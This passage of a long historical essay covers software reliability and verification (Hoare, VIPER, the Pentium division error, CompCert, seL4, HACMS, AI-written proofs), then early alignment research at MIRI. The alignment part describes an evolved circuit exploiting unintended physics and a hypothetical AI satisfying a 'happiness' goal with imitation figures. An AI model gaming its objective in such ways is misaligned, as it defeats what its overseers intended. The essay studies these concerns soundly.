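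MacKenzie was more cautious than Hoare's summary suggests. According to yabrielus's (2018) notes on *MacKenzie (1994), "Computer-related accidental death"*, MacKenzie called his data insufficient and found that design faults alone rarely caused a death. Usually several things went wrong together, often including how people and computers interacted. People also prevent accidents. Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) argues that Hoare left out the operators who keep such systems running, so the whole system became reliable, but not necessarily its software.

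MacKenzie also suggested that warnings about computers can help prevent the harm they predict, because people take more care with a computer they think is dangerous. Such warnings may therefore partly explain the low death toll. The toll has grown since. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and Worldcrunch reported at the time that the investigation pointed increasingly towards the software.

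Still, even 40 deaths among several thousand would be only about 1%, and the telephone network did work. Something had kept those errors from doing the damage people expected.

### Reviews and tests

Hoare's explanation begins with management. Most failed projects start to go wrong before anyone writes code, because nobody has worked out what the customer needs. Well-run companies therefore made designers present their decisions at each stage to experienced colleagues and explain why they thought them correct. If the reviewers weren't satisfied, the designer had to redo the work and present it again. This is close to the social process that De Millo and colleagues found missing from program proofs. The reviewers examined an informal argument short enough to follow, and Hoare thought mistakes were much easier to find in a line of reasoning than in a line of code.

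Testing's contribution was harder to explain, because tests cover little of a large system. Hoare reports that the standard tests that companies reran after every change executed less than 30% of the code. His answer is that a good test checks the way people produce the software as well as the software itself. When a car factory finds a faulty part, it also looks for the machine or working habit that caused the fault, and correcting the cause improves thousands of parts that nobody tested. Software teams could likewise trace a failed test to its cause and change how they worked. They could also write more tests than they had time to run and pick some at random at the last minute, so that programmers could not tailor the code to the tests.

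In *Retrospective* (2009), written 40 years after his article on assertions, Hoare said he had been "spectacularly wrong" to expect testing to become less effective as programs grew. He had not seen that tests "test the programmer, not the program". He thought that programmers who kept failing left the profession, and that the judgement of those who remained made programs useful and nearly correct.

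This is plausible, but his evidence was mostly the opinions of programmers and managers at companies such as IBM and Digital. In 2007 the US National Academies still found a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how often software fails and which methods help. The Shape of Code's *1970s the founding decade of software reliability research* (2024) similarly concludes that tools have improved enormously, but researchers hardly understand the causes of reliability better than they did at the end of the 1970s and have rarely studied the people who write and use the programs.

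### Why fixing a few errors helps so much

Programmers often fix only the error in front of them. Hoare compares this to swatting the mosquitoes that bite, which doesn't get rid of mosquitoes because more keep coming from the swamp. It works with software because some errors cause trouble far more often than others.

Suppose a new program has 1,000 errors. Across all its users, ten of the errors each cause a failure once a day, 90 each cause one every 100 days, and 900 each cause one every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. The program starts with 10 + 0.9 + 0.09 = 10.99 failures a day. Programmers fix each error the first time it causes a failure, and introduce no new ones. If an error causes failures at random, on average r times a day, the chance that it causes none in t days is $e^{-rt}$. The expected results are as follows.

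| Time in use | Errors left | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 10.99 |
| 30 days | 964 | 0.76 |
| 1 year | 870 | 0.11 |
| 2 years | 837 | 0.084 |
| 3 years | 807 | 0.081 |

After a year, failures have fallen by 99%, although 87% of the errors remain. The third year's work removes another 30 errors and reduces failures by only about 4%.

Hoare gives figures for the late stage of this process. In a mature system, analysis of a newly found error often suggests that the same circumstances will not recur for 5,000 years. If users find 100 such errors a year, the code must contain about half a million. Fixing each one as it appears would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by a fifth, even if no repair introduced a new error. Fifty million lines with ten errors per thousand lines would contain half a million errors, so the estimate fits the early warnings about the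 number of errors, although those warnings were wrong about how many would matter.

Most customers also do much the same things every day, even though a program has many possible paths. When they do hit an error, they often find it easier to work around it than report it. But each new version brings new errors, and the failure rate rises sharply again. Programmers told Hoare that they spent nearly half their time correcting errors, far more than Hill's survey suggests, although the two figures may not cover the same work.

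### Spare capacity

Hoare's last engineering explanation is deliberate over-engineering. Civil engineers make a beam at least twice as strong as the worst load requires. Programmers cannot measure strength this way, but as memory and processing became cheap, they could use more of both than strictly necessary. They reserved more space than any record should need, avoided clever tricks that saved time or memory, and checked again for conditions that other code had supposedly ruled out. A system might stop waiting for a reply after a set time, or ignore a message that looked implausible.

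Telephone exchanges also ran programs called software audits, which went through the system's central tables and reset any suspicious entry to a safe value. Hoare reports that these audits lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. A reset might lose a call, but the caller could dial again. Hoare would not recommend the method for air traffic control, where losing a record could cause a plane crash.

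Other critical systems have the same difficulty, because engineers cannot wait for a few disasters to learn what to fix. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that establishing the necessary reliability would take an impractically large amount of testing. By the same arithmetic as for the heater, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

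Over-engineering also produces a lot of extra code. According to Hoare, less than 20% of the code in a large system ever runs in normal testing and operation. This may be partly because so much of the code guards against things that never happen. Programmers still have to write and maintain the unused code, and it may contain errors.

### What theory contributed

None of this required a proof, yet Hoare concluded that practice owed a great deal to research on proof. He was addressing a conference of formal-methods researchers and had spent most of his career on the subject, so his claim is worth checking against his examples.

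Theory clearly influenced practice in structured programming, which means writing programs without jumps, the instructions that send execution to an arbitrary line. Programmers had been proud of their skill with jumps, and IBM's managers needed to know that banning them would do no harm. A theorem by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini reassured the managers that code without jumps could do everything that code with jumps could. It is less clear that structured programming made programs more reliable. Hoare points out that proofs about structured programs are simpler, which is a good reason to expect people to understand the programs better, but he gives no measurements.

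Data types are a stronger example. A programmer declares that a variable holds a whole number, and the compiler then rejects any program that puts a name in it. In effect, the compiler proves a small theorem about every program it accepts, and no programmer has to write or read the proof. Many languages of the time left gaps in this protection, and Regehr (2012), discussing Hoare's paper, asked whether anyone could quantify the benefit of closing them. One commenter said that programmers on a large IBM project became three to four times as productive after switching from C++ to Java, a stricter language, but conceded that Java's automatic memory management could account for half of the gain.

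Hoare's comparison of Algol 60 and Cobol, two languages from around 1960, is weaker. Algol 60 was modelled on mathematics and Cobol on English. Later languages took up Algol's ideas, while Hoare calls Cobol an "evolutionary dead end". This shows that Algol interested language designers more, but not that it produced more reliable programs. As an example of software that did real work, De Millo and colleagues chose a Cobol system that prints cheques.

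When Hoare joined Microsoft after retiring from his university in 1999, he was surprised to find programmers widely using assertions for testing rather than proof. The computer checked the assertions during overnight tests, and a false one showed the programmers roughly where an error was. Hoare decided that his basic mistake had been to set proof against testing when each could support the other.

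So theory did help, most clearly where a tool could automatically apply an idea to programs people were already writing. Programmers did not have to limit themselves to programs that someone could prove correct. We can't tell from Hoare's examples whether they would have got these ideas without the research on proof, but in several cases the proof rules at least explained why a habit was a good one.

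### The errors that attackers look for

All of this assumes that failures happen by accident. Suppose that one in twenty of the errors in the earlier example would let an intruder in, however rarely it causes trouble in ordinary use. The program starts with 50 such holes and still has about 44 after a year. Debugging has reduced accidental failures by 99% but the number of holes by only 13%. An attacker who has found an error can create the circumstances that trigger it instead of waiting 27 years for them to occur. Code that hardly ever runs becomes a liability too, because an attacker may find a way to run it.

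Regehr called security the "Achilles' Heel" of software. Companies released programs, waited for someone to find a hole, and sent out a patch. The best solution Regehr knew of was full formal verification of security properties, some of which would be very hard to state. Patches can also cause failures. Thimbleby notes that a faulty update to a CrowdStrike security product crashed 8.5 million PCs around the world on 19 July 2024. The designers of the Orange Book systems had planned for a deliberate attacker from the start, but few customers had wanted to pay for the result.

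Hoare had long supposed that a fatal accident, perhaps followed by an expensive lawsuit, would persuade companies to take proof seriously. But when a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the managers ordered more tests, which was reasonable because a test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the error. The industry became interested in proof because of hackers, whose occasional attacks shut down business around the world at an estimated cost of $4 billion each. Hoare admitted that nobody had predicted this. No reasonable set of tests could remove the errors that hackers exploited, so companies began to use programs that analyze the code itself, and found that basing the analysis on proof was often cheaper than dealing with a flood of false alarms.

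## Where did proof catch up with practice?

An arithmetic error that a proof could have ruled out cost Intel money in 1994, before hackers made companies pay for such errors. Chip makers were already using proofs routinely by 2002, when a reviewer wrote in Times Higher Education's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* that 50 years of work had "failed to create anything of significant practical use". However, the best-known earlier attempt to sell a proved chip had ended in a legal dispute.

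### VIPER and the meaning of "proof"

In 1983 researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British defence laboratory, began applying their software analysis methods to hardware. The Ministry of Defence feared that computer errors had already killed people and would kill more. The result was VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, which its designers kept simple. It had few registers and no interrupts, and it halted on an illegal instruction, an unexpected overflow or a memory access that took too long.

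The VIPER team described the chip at four levels of detail, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates. They planned to prove that each level did what the level above required. Brock and Hunt (1991) examined these proofs for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

| Step to prove | What was tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
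| From instructions to phases of execution | RSRE's proof by hand | Invalid, because the description of the phases contained errors |
| The same step, with the errors corrected | Machine-checked proof by Avra Cohn of Cambridge, which took six months and over a million elementary inferences | Complete, but the plan changed and no later step used it |
| From instructions to blocks, such as the arithmetic unit | Cohn's analysis with a proof program | Unfinished |
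| From blocks to gates | RSRE's simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |

The simulation used a method that RSRE called intelligent exhaustion. An AND gate outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0, so a single test with the other input marked "unknown" replaces two. With enough of these shortcuts, a few thousand patterns can cover every possible input. The shortcuts hardly help with arithmetic, where almost any digit can affect the result, so the team checked the 32-bit arithmetic unit as eight four-bit slices and argued informally that the slices worked together.

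The specification had gaps too. It defined addition as an operation on patterns of bits, with no reference to negative numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that adding two signed numbers gives their sum. It also left out resets and slow memory, and therefore some of the chip's main safety features.

Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". They had an interest in the comparison, since Hunt had designed a rival verified processor, but Cohn had reached much the same view. They also acknowledged that RSRE had specified the chip more thoroughly than usual and that its simulations had exposed errors that ordinary simulations would almost certainly have missed.

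An advertisement in 1988 had nevertheless promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. The first customer outside defence was Teknis, an Australian company building a control system for railway signals and crossings. In July 1990, according to a *Computer Weekly* article reproduced in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990), Teknis threatened to sue the ministry and its licensee, Charter Technologies, for misrepresentation. Cohn had warned RSRE two years earlier that people might take such claims to mean the design could not fail, possibly with "catastrophic results". Charter claimed that nobody had shown it Cohn's report until mid-1989.

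Charter then took legal action itself. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie recalls that he and two colleagues predicted in 1987 that a court might soon have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. The VIPER case would have reached court if Charter had not gone bankrupt. Boyer and Moore define a formal proof as a sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed mechanical rule. VIPER had no such proof connecting its gates to its instructions. The project's leader, John Kershaw, admitted the gaps but was confident in the design because of informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips.

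That confidence may have been justified. A minister told Parliament in May 1991 that nobody had found an error in the design, but that the ministry did not use VIPER in any of its own safety-critical systems (Hansard, 1991). The proof was the main reason to choose VIPER over a faster chip, so its missing steps left customers with little reason to buy it.

### The Pentium division error

Intel's Pentium processor was already in millions of computers when Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed in 1994 that it sometimes divided incorrectly. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382.

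The Pentium divided much as people do on paper, but in base four and with digits from −2 to 2. Let x be the current remainder divided by the divisor. At each step the chip looked up a digit q in a table, and the new value was

$$x' = 4x - q.$$

The method works as long as x stays between −2/3 and 2/3. Then 4x lies between −8/3 and 8/3, and some digit always brings x′ back into range. For example, if 4x is between 4/3 and 8/3, the digit 2 leaves a result between −2/3 and 2/3. So if every entry in the table is right, x always stays in range, and each new digit cuts the largest possible error in the answer to a quarter of its previous size.

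Five table entries that should have been 2 were 0, because the script that loaded the table omitted them. They were at the top of the range, so using one of them left x′ close to 8/3. Even choosing the largest digit, 2, at the next step could not reduce x′, since 4x′ − 2 is greater than x′ whenever x′ is greater than 2/3.

Testing was unlikely to catch the mistake, because only about one random division in nine billion went wrong. Intel estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM assumed far more divisions a day and numbers that were less random, and estimated an error every 24 days. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. IBM then stopped shipping its Pentium computers, and in December 1994 Intel offered a replacement to everyone. It set aside $475 million for the cost.

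This gave chip makers a stronger reason to use proof. A software company could send out a patch, but a chip maker might have to replace millions of chips because of five numbers. In 1995 J. Moore and Matt Kaufmann, of the company where Brock and Hunt worked, joined Tom Lynch of AMD to prove the division program of AMD's next processor correct. Intel extended its own use of proof over the following years. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that for the Core i7 they had made formal verification the main check on the part of the processor that carries out instructions, and had dropped the usual coverage-driven testing of that part. The work took about 20 person-years, which Intel could spread over a very large number of chips.

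Better methods mattered as well as incentives. In 1986 Randal Bryant published a compact way to represent what a circuit does for every possible input. Brock and Hunt later recommended it for VIPER's successors, and in 1996 Bryant showed that it could have exposed an error like the Pentium's.

Chip makers also had an agreed definition of correct arithmetic, which a committee took from 1977 to 1985 to reach. MacKenzie describes a long argument about how to handle results too small for the normal format. Digital's computers replaced them with zero, so if Y − X was that small, (Y − X) + X came out as X instead of Y. Intel favoured keeping such numbers at reduced precision, which added complexity and caused some oddities of its own. Neither side could prove that its arithmetic was right, but once the committee had voted on a standard, people could prove that a chip followed it.

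### A compiler that random tests could not fault

Programmers also depend on compilers, which translate their code into machine instructions. A compiler error can put a fault into a correct program and so undermine any proof about the source code. In 2005 Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute INRIA began to build CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that, if the source code has a well-defined meaning, any program CompCert produces from it behaves only in ways the source allows. CompCert translates code in a series of small steps, and the team proved each step separately, then chained the proofs together. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

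Regehr and three colleagues at the University of Utah ran a rare independent test of such a guarantee. Their program Csmith, described in 2011, generates random C programs that avoid constructions whose meaning C leaves open. Each generated program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and ran the results. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly.

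Over three years, the Csmith team reported more than 325 previously unknown errors, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. At first this included CompCert, though its mistranslations came from an early stage that its correctness proof did not cover. Csmith also made CompCert produce instructions with numbers too large for the space available, because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit. By early 2011, CompCert's latest version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslation, after about six years of processor time.

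The errors were in unproved code and in the model, as the theory of guarantees predicts. Random testing worked well for finding them because it did not depend on the proof's assumptions. The comparison favours CompCert a little, since it performs fewer optimizations than GCC and so has fewer chances to go wrong. Leroy reported in 2009 that programs compiled with CompCert ran only 12% slower on average than those GCC produced at its second optimization level. A maker of emergency generators for nuclear power stations adopted CompCert, but most programmers stayed with GCC and LLVM.

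### The seL4 kernel

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research institute NICTA produced the proof of actual kernel code that the Orange Book had put off. Their kernel, seL4, had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. They proved that the C code can do only what the specification permits, so it cannot, for example, write beyond the end of a buffer or follow an invalid pointer. Along the way, the team found 160 errors in the C code, 16 of which testing and use by students had also revealed.

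The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about two lines of C per person per working day, at the bottom of the range of two to six estimated when the Orange Book was written. Without the nine person-years spent on tools that other projects could reuse, it is between three and four. By this crude measure, experts had not become faster at proving code. The project was feasible mainly because the kernel was so small. The designers had left as much as possible to programs outside the kernel, and had allowed it to be interrupted only at a few chosen points.

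The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. By 2013 the researchers no longer had to trust the compiler for one type of processor, because they had checked the compiled code against the C. They had also proved that, in a suitably configured system, information cannot flow between programs that are supposed to be separate, a guarantee that designers of the Orange Book systems had wanted.

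That result does not cover timing. Suppose two programs take turns on a processor and share its cache, a small, fast memory. The first fills different parts of the cache depending on a secret. By timing its own reads, the second can learn which parts the first used. This leak does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's model of the machine has no clock. In January 2018 researchers announced the Spectre attacks, which used such measurements to extract secrets from correct programs on ordinary processors.

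### Verified software under attack

From 2012, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested verified software against attackers. A team of professional hackers first took control of an ordinary small quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software with verified components and programming languages that rule out common errors. The hackers had the source code and six weeks to attack the new version, but did not find a way in.

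HACMS went on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its computer ran seL4, with some of the older software running on Linux in a separate compartment, much as Digital's cancelled kernel had let customers keep VMS. This time the hackers started with full control of the Linux compartment. They could crash it but could not get out of it or disturb the flight.

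Six weeks without a break-in does not prove that a system is secure, but tiger teams in the 1970s had seemed to get in every time. It is harder to tell how much the proofs contributed, because HACMS also introduced safer languages and a cleaner design. David Dalrymple was less cautious in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published by ARIA, a British research agency. He said HACMS had proved that verified software can be "meaningfully secure", and gave this as a reason for his ARIA programme to work towards a verified firewall.

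### Proofs written by AI

All these projects needed years of work by scarce specialists. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argued that language models would soon change this, because proof is an unusually safe job to give them. If a model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. An engineer reported in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's coding agent, then new, still needed a human "project manager" for such work. By September 2026 it needed much less help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

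The largest result for software came a month later. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them were in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, or feeding it enormous numbers of random inputs.

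Each library already had small test programs that passed such inputs to it. The researchers automatically turned these tests into specifications. Claude had to prove that the program would survive every input of less than 64 megabytes, of which there are more than $2^{500,000,000}$, whereas a fuzzer would check them one at a time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and establish that each exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

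OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work also found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude prepared fixes as well, and it had to repair some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines. OpenNET reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions typically needs 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody will read them, so people have to trust the proof checker, as Maurer suggested in 1979.

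The guarantee is much narrower than seL4's. A library that returned the wrong answer without crashing would pass. The proofs cover only what the test programs do with a library in a single thread. They also assume a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor that few desktop computers or servers use. Claude did prove a stronger property in at least one case, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published description of its format.

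Most servers and many PCs have x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a whole Linux program on such a processor. The companies combined AI models with expert guidance. *lf-lean* reports that Theorem verified translations between two proof languages 350 times faster than people could by hand. Translation starts from a finished original, so the speedup may well be smaller for new programs.

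### What the successes have in common

VIPER's proof failed even though the processor was small, which makes verification easier. Brock and Hunt contrast VIPER with Hunt's own FM8502, a processor whose designers used one logic and one proof program from the gates up to a programming language. VIPER's team used several languages and connected them only with informal arguments. Newer methods take less work and have made small processors easier to verify. The verification of one began as an undergraduate project at the University of Oxford, and its developer has applied the same framework to a related chip in wide use.

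Stability matters because each change can break a proof. When the seL4 team added a feature that affected most of the kernel, they changed less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about 17% of the original proof effort. De Millo and colleagues were right that changes would take a lot of work, but too pessimistic in doubting that proofs could survive them. If AI can redo a proof overnight, size and stability will matter less, since they mattered mainly because expert time was scarce.

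Making proofs easier to produce does not make it easier to say what a program should do. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and people have agreed about its meaning for centuries, but a program's intended behavior is seldom so easy to state or agree on. Symbolic Software (2026), in a public quarrel with the developer CE Labs, reported three bugs in CE Labs' verified encryption code: two in the mathematical specification and one in a proof that the documentation called complete. A proof may also cover less of a system than people assume. After a bug came to light in a system that companies had announced they would formally verify, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the proof covered only certain parts of it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells expertise in writing specifications and models, argue in *The proof is in the spec*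 that this work is now the bottleneck, and these cases support them.

Intel had to pay for its own mistake, which gave it a reason to fund proofs. When a member of Parliament asked the Ministry of Defence to accept full responsibility for harm caused by errors in VIPER's design, the minister answered only that the law would decide. But producing a proof does not seem to require a maker with money at stake. Research institutes paid for CompCert and seL4, DARPA paid for HACMS, and the volunteers who maintain many open-source libraries bear little of the cost when their code fails. An outside sponsor can pay instead, though it may have less influence than Intel had over whether anyone uses the result.

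Demand for the product itself seems to matter most in whether verified products get used. Intel's customers got verified arithmetic without asking for it, because it came inside a processor they were buying anyway. CompCert accepts ordinary C programs but won only a specialized market, perhaps because GCC was free, faster and good enough for most people. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* similarly recommends choosing small, widely used programs with "concrete plans for adoption". The 123 libraries are already popular, so nobody has to persuade programmers to switch to them. Users benefit from a repair as soon as they install it, but the proof covers only the RISC-V version, and most users run a different one.

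## Why did early alignment researchers avoid neural networks?

Verification has worked best for kernels, compilers and libraries, where people can say fairly exactly what the program should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), which he co-founded in 2000, wanted similar confidence about a machine that nobody had built and whose proper goals nobody could state. Until 2016 the institute's technical work was mostly theory and avoided neural networks. Yudkowsky doubted that they would become intelligent just because people hoped so, but his more lasting objection was that nobody could tell how a network reached its decisions.

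### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that can plan in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. He expected such systems to improve themselves, perhaps far beyond human ability. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Ideally, a Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

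This was more an ambition than a specification. Yudkowsky admitted in the same document that, apart from a few commonsense remarks, he had not yet said what friendly behaviour consists of. Seven years later, a commenter on his blog was still asking for a formal definition, calling it "a reasonable minimum requirement".

Yudkowsky wrote in *Ghosts in the Machine* that whatever part of the program works out the decision is the AI, so designers have to get that part right. They could not make a selfish AI Friendly by adding a conscience module to override its impulses. The designers of security kernels had hoped to check one small component and leave everything above it unchecked, but Yudkowsky thought a mind could not be divided that way.

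Yudkowsky (2008) argued in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that nobody could invent friendliness at the moment it was first needed and add it to a finished design. The neural networks of the time had grown powerful through decades of small adjustments by people who were not thinking about this problem, and they were opaque in a way nobody could easily fix. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, had a related fault, because the code it produces usually does what the tests reward but may also do something else. Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was a world with a full set of mature, public techniques that could produce an unfriendly AI, but could not produce a friendly one unless somebody redid thirty years of work.

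Much of this depends on his picture of an AI that rewrites itself repeatedly and has to keep exactly the same goal each time. If each rewrite preserves the goal with a probability of 99.9%, the chance that the original goal survives 1,000 rewrites is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A method that works "most of the time" would then be far too unreliable. But this calculation applies only if nobody notices and corrects mistakes. If people train each new version and can inspect or retrain it, a small error need not be permanent, and the case against imprecise methods is weaker.

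A draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006), gives a more general reason to prefer designs that people can analyze. No procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it multiplies correctly, but engineers still build chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can design a bridge that will certainly carry 30 tons without having to predict what an arbitrary heap of steel will carry. Some researchers had expected layered networks to turn out intelligent without knowing why they would, and Yudkowsky compared them to alchemists.

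The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but a method might still exist for the networks people actually train, so the theorem is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem. The comparison with bridges is a better argument because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe.

Others besides Yudkowsky found neural networks opaque. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes a specialist who said that experts in safety-related fields were suspicious of machine learning because they often could not interpret or validate what it had learned. Avoiding neural networks also seemed to have few drawbacks in 2008, when few people expected them to lead the field.

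The institute's broader claim was more controversial. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described it as the belief that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably lead to disaster. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject but found no clear argument for this belief, so he put one together himself.

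### The agenda of 2014

In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a record of a discussion with a charitable funder, Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it". MIRI planned to find people who could map out the theoretical problems, and the money to pay them. A year later, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gave a proper list of problems and a fuller argument for working on them.

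Soares and Fallenstein begin with an experiment from 2002, in which a program used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program found a circuit that used the tracks on its own circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. If the researchers had run the search in a simulation with only the features that seemed relevant, the program would never have found this solution. Soares and Fallenstein expected a smarter-than-human system to find far stranger solutions, and a single bad one might be catastrophic. They concluded that even extensive testing and a feeling that the system would keep working were not enough.

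Early alignment researchers wanted people to understand exactly what problem an AI system should solve and exactly why that particular system could be expected to solve it. Theorists could start on the first question immediately, but the second would have to wait until somebody had a practical design.

Their model for this was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from what came before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could, in principle, play perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game, and marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss. Then it works backwards to the opening position, assuming that the player to move always chooses the best available result, to find the best first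 move.

No computer could finish this calculation, but it defines what a practical chess program is approximating. A programmer who stops the search after a few moves and estimates who is ahead knows that the estimate stands in for the result of the full search. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence. This is much harder because the world, unlike chess, doesn't come with complete rules or an agreed definition of winning.

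They proposed four topics under the name "highly reliable agent design":

- Realistic world-models. In the standard theory of ideal prediction, the predictor sits outside the world and receives information about it one bit at a time. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about. It also has to connect its goals to its model of the world. If somebody defines "diamond" in terms of atoms, an AI whose physics is quantum mechanics has to work out what in its model counts as an atom.
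- Decision theory. To choose an action, an agent has to consider what would happen if it did things that it will not in fact do. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defecting, even though the copy is bound to make the same move.
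- Logical uncertainty. Somebody may know exactly how a machine works and still not know what it will do, because working it out would take too long. Standard probability theory does not allow for this.
- Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot check all the successor's decisions in advance, or the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gets in the way, because a consistent formal system of any real power cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on such a system therefore cannot prove that a successor using the same system is consistent.

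Soares and Fallenstein explained that they chose these topics because they wanted problems that were tractable, that few others were studying, that would help with alignment in particular, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. By "tractable" they meant concrete problems on which somebody could make progress immediately. They also saw specifying good goals and making AI tolerate its programmers' mistakes as large challenges, but they thought the design of reliable agents offered the most questions of this sort. They called program verification "absolutely crucial" and left it out mainly because other people were already working on it.

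This is a reasonable way for a small group to pick its first projects. But it means the list partly reflects what a few mathematicians could do in 2014, and a tractable problem is not necessarily the most important one. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that most of the work of aligning a real system was difficult or impossible to begin before anyone had a working design.

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda suggested that an AI might learn human values from examples, because they thought writing those values down as rules was as hopeless as writing a rule that recognizes cats. But they worried about how the AI would generalize. An AI that had seen many happy people labelled "good" might build simple mechanical figures that imitate happiness. They conceded that somebody might reach superintelligence with poorly understood methods, but thought it unlikely that anyone could then align the result.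 This prediction, more than any theorem, was why they wanted theory to come first.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known technical result concerns logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) starts from a defect in ordinary probability theory. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, then logicians also count "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ" as true, because anything implies a true statement. A perfect reasoner must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

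Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a system that could give such a statement a sensible probability first and improve that probability later. Their system assigns probabilities to statements in a formal language such as arithmetic, including famous conjectures, claims about what a long computation will output, and claims about the system's own probabilities. It revises these probabilities every day while a slow proof program adds to a list of theorems.

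To define what makes the numbers good, they treat the numbers as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A trader is a program that looks at the prices each day and decides what to buy and sell. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. An outcome counts as possible if the theorems proved so far have not ruled it out. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

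Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", although only about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader starts with $1 and sells one share for every $2 it has, then waits for the proof program to settle that digit before it bets again.

- If the digit is not a 7, the trader keeps the 30 cents for each share, and its money grows by 15%.
- If the digit is a 7, it also has to pay out $1 for each share, and its money shrinks by 35%.

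Over ten typical bets, the trader's money is multiplied by $1.15^9 \times 0.65$, or about 2.3. The trader can never lose more than its initial dollar, and its winnings have no limit, so a market that kept charging 30 cents would not be a logical inductor. If no efficient method can predict the digits any better, the price has to approach 10 cents.

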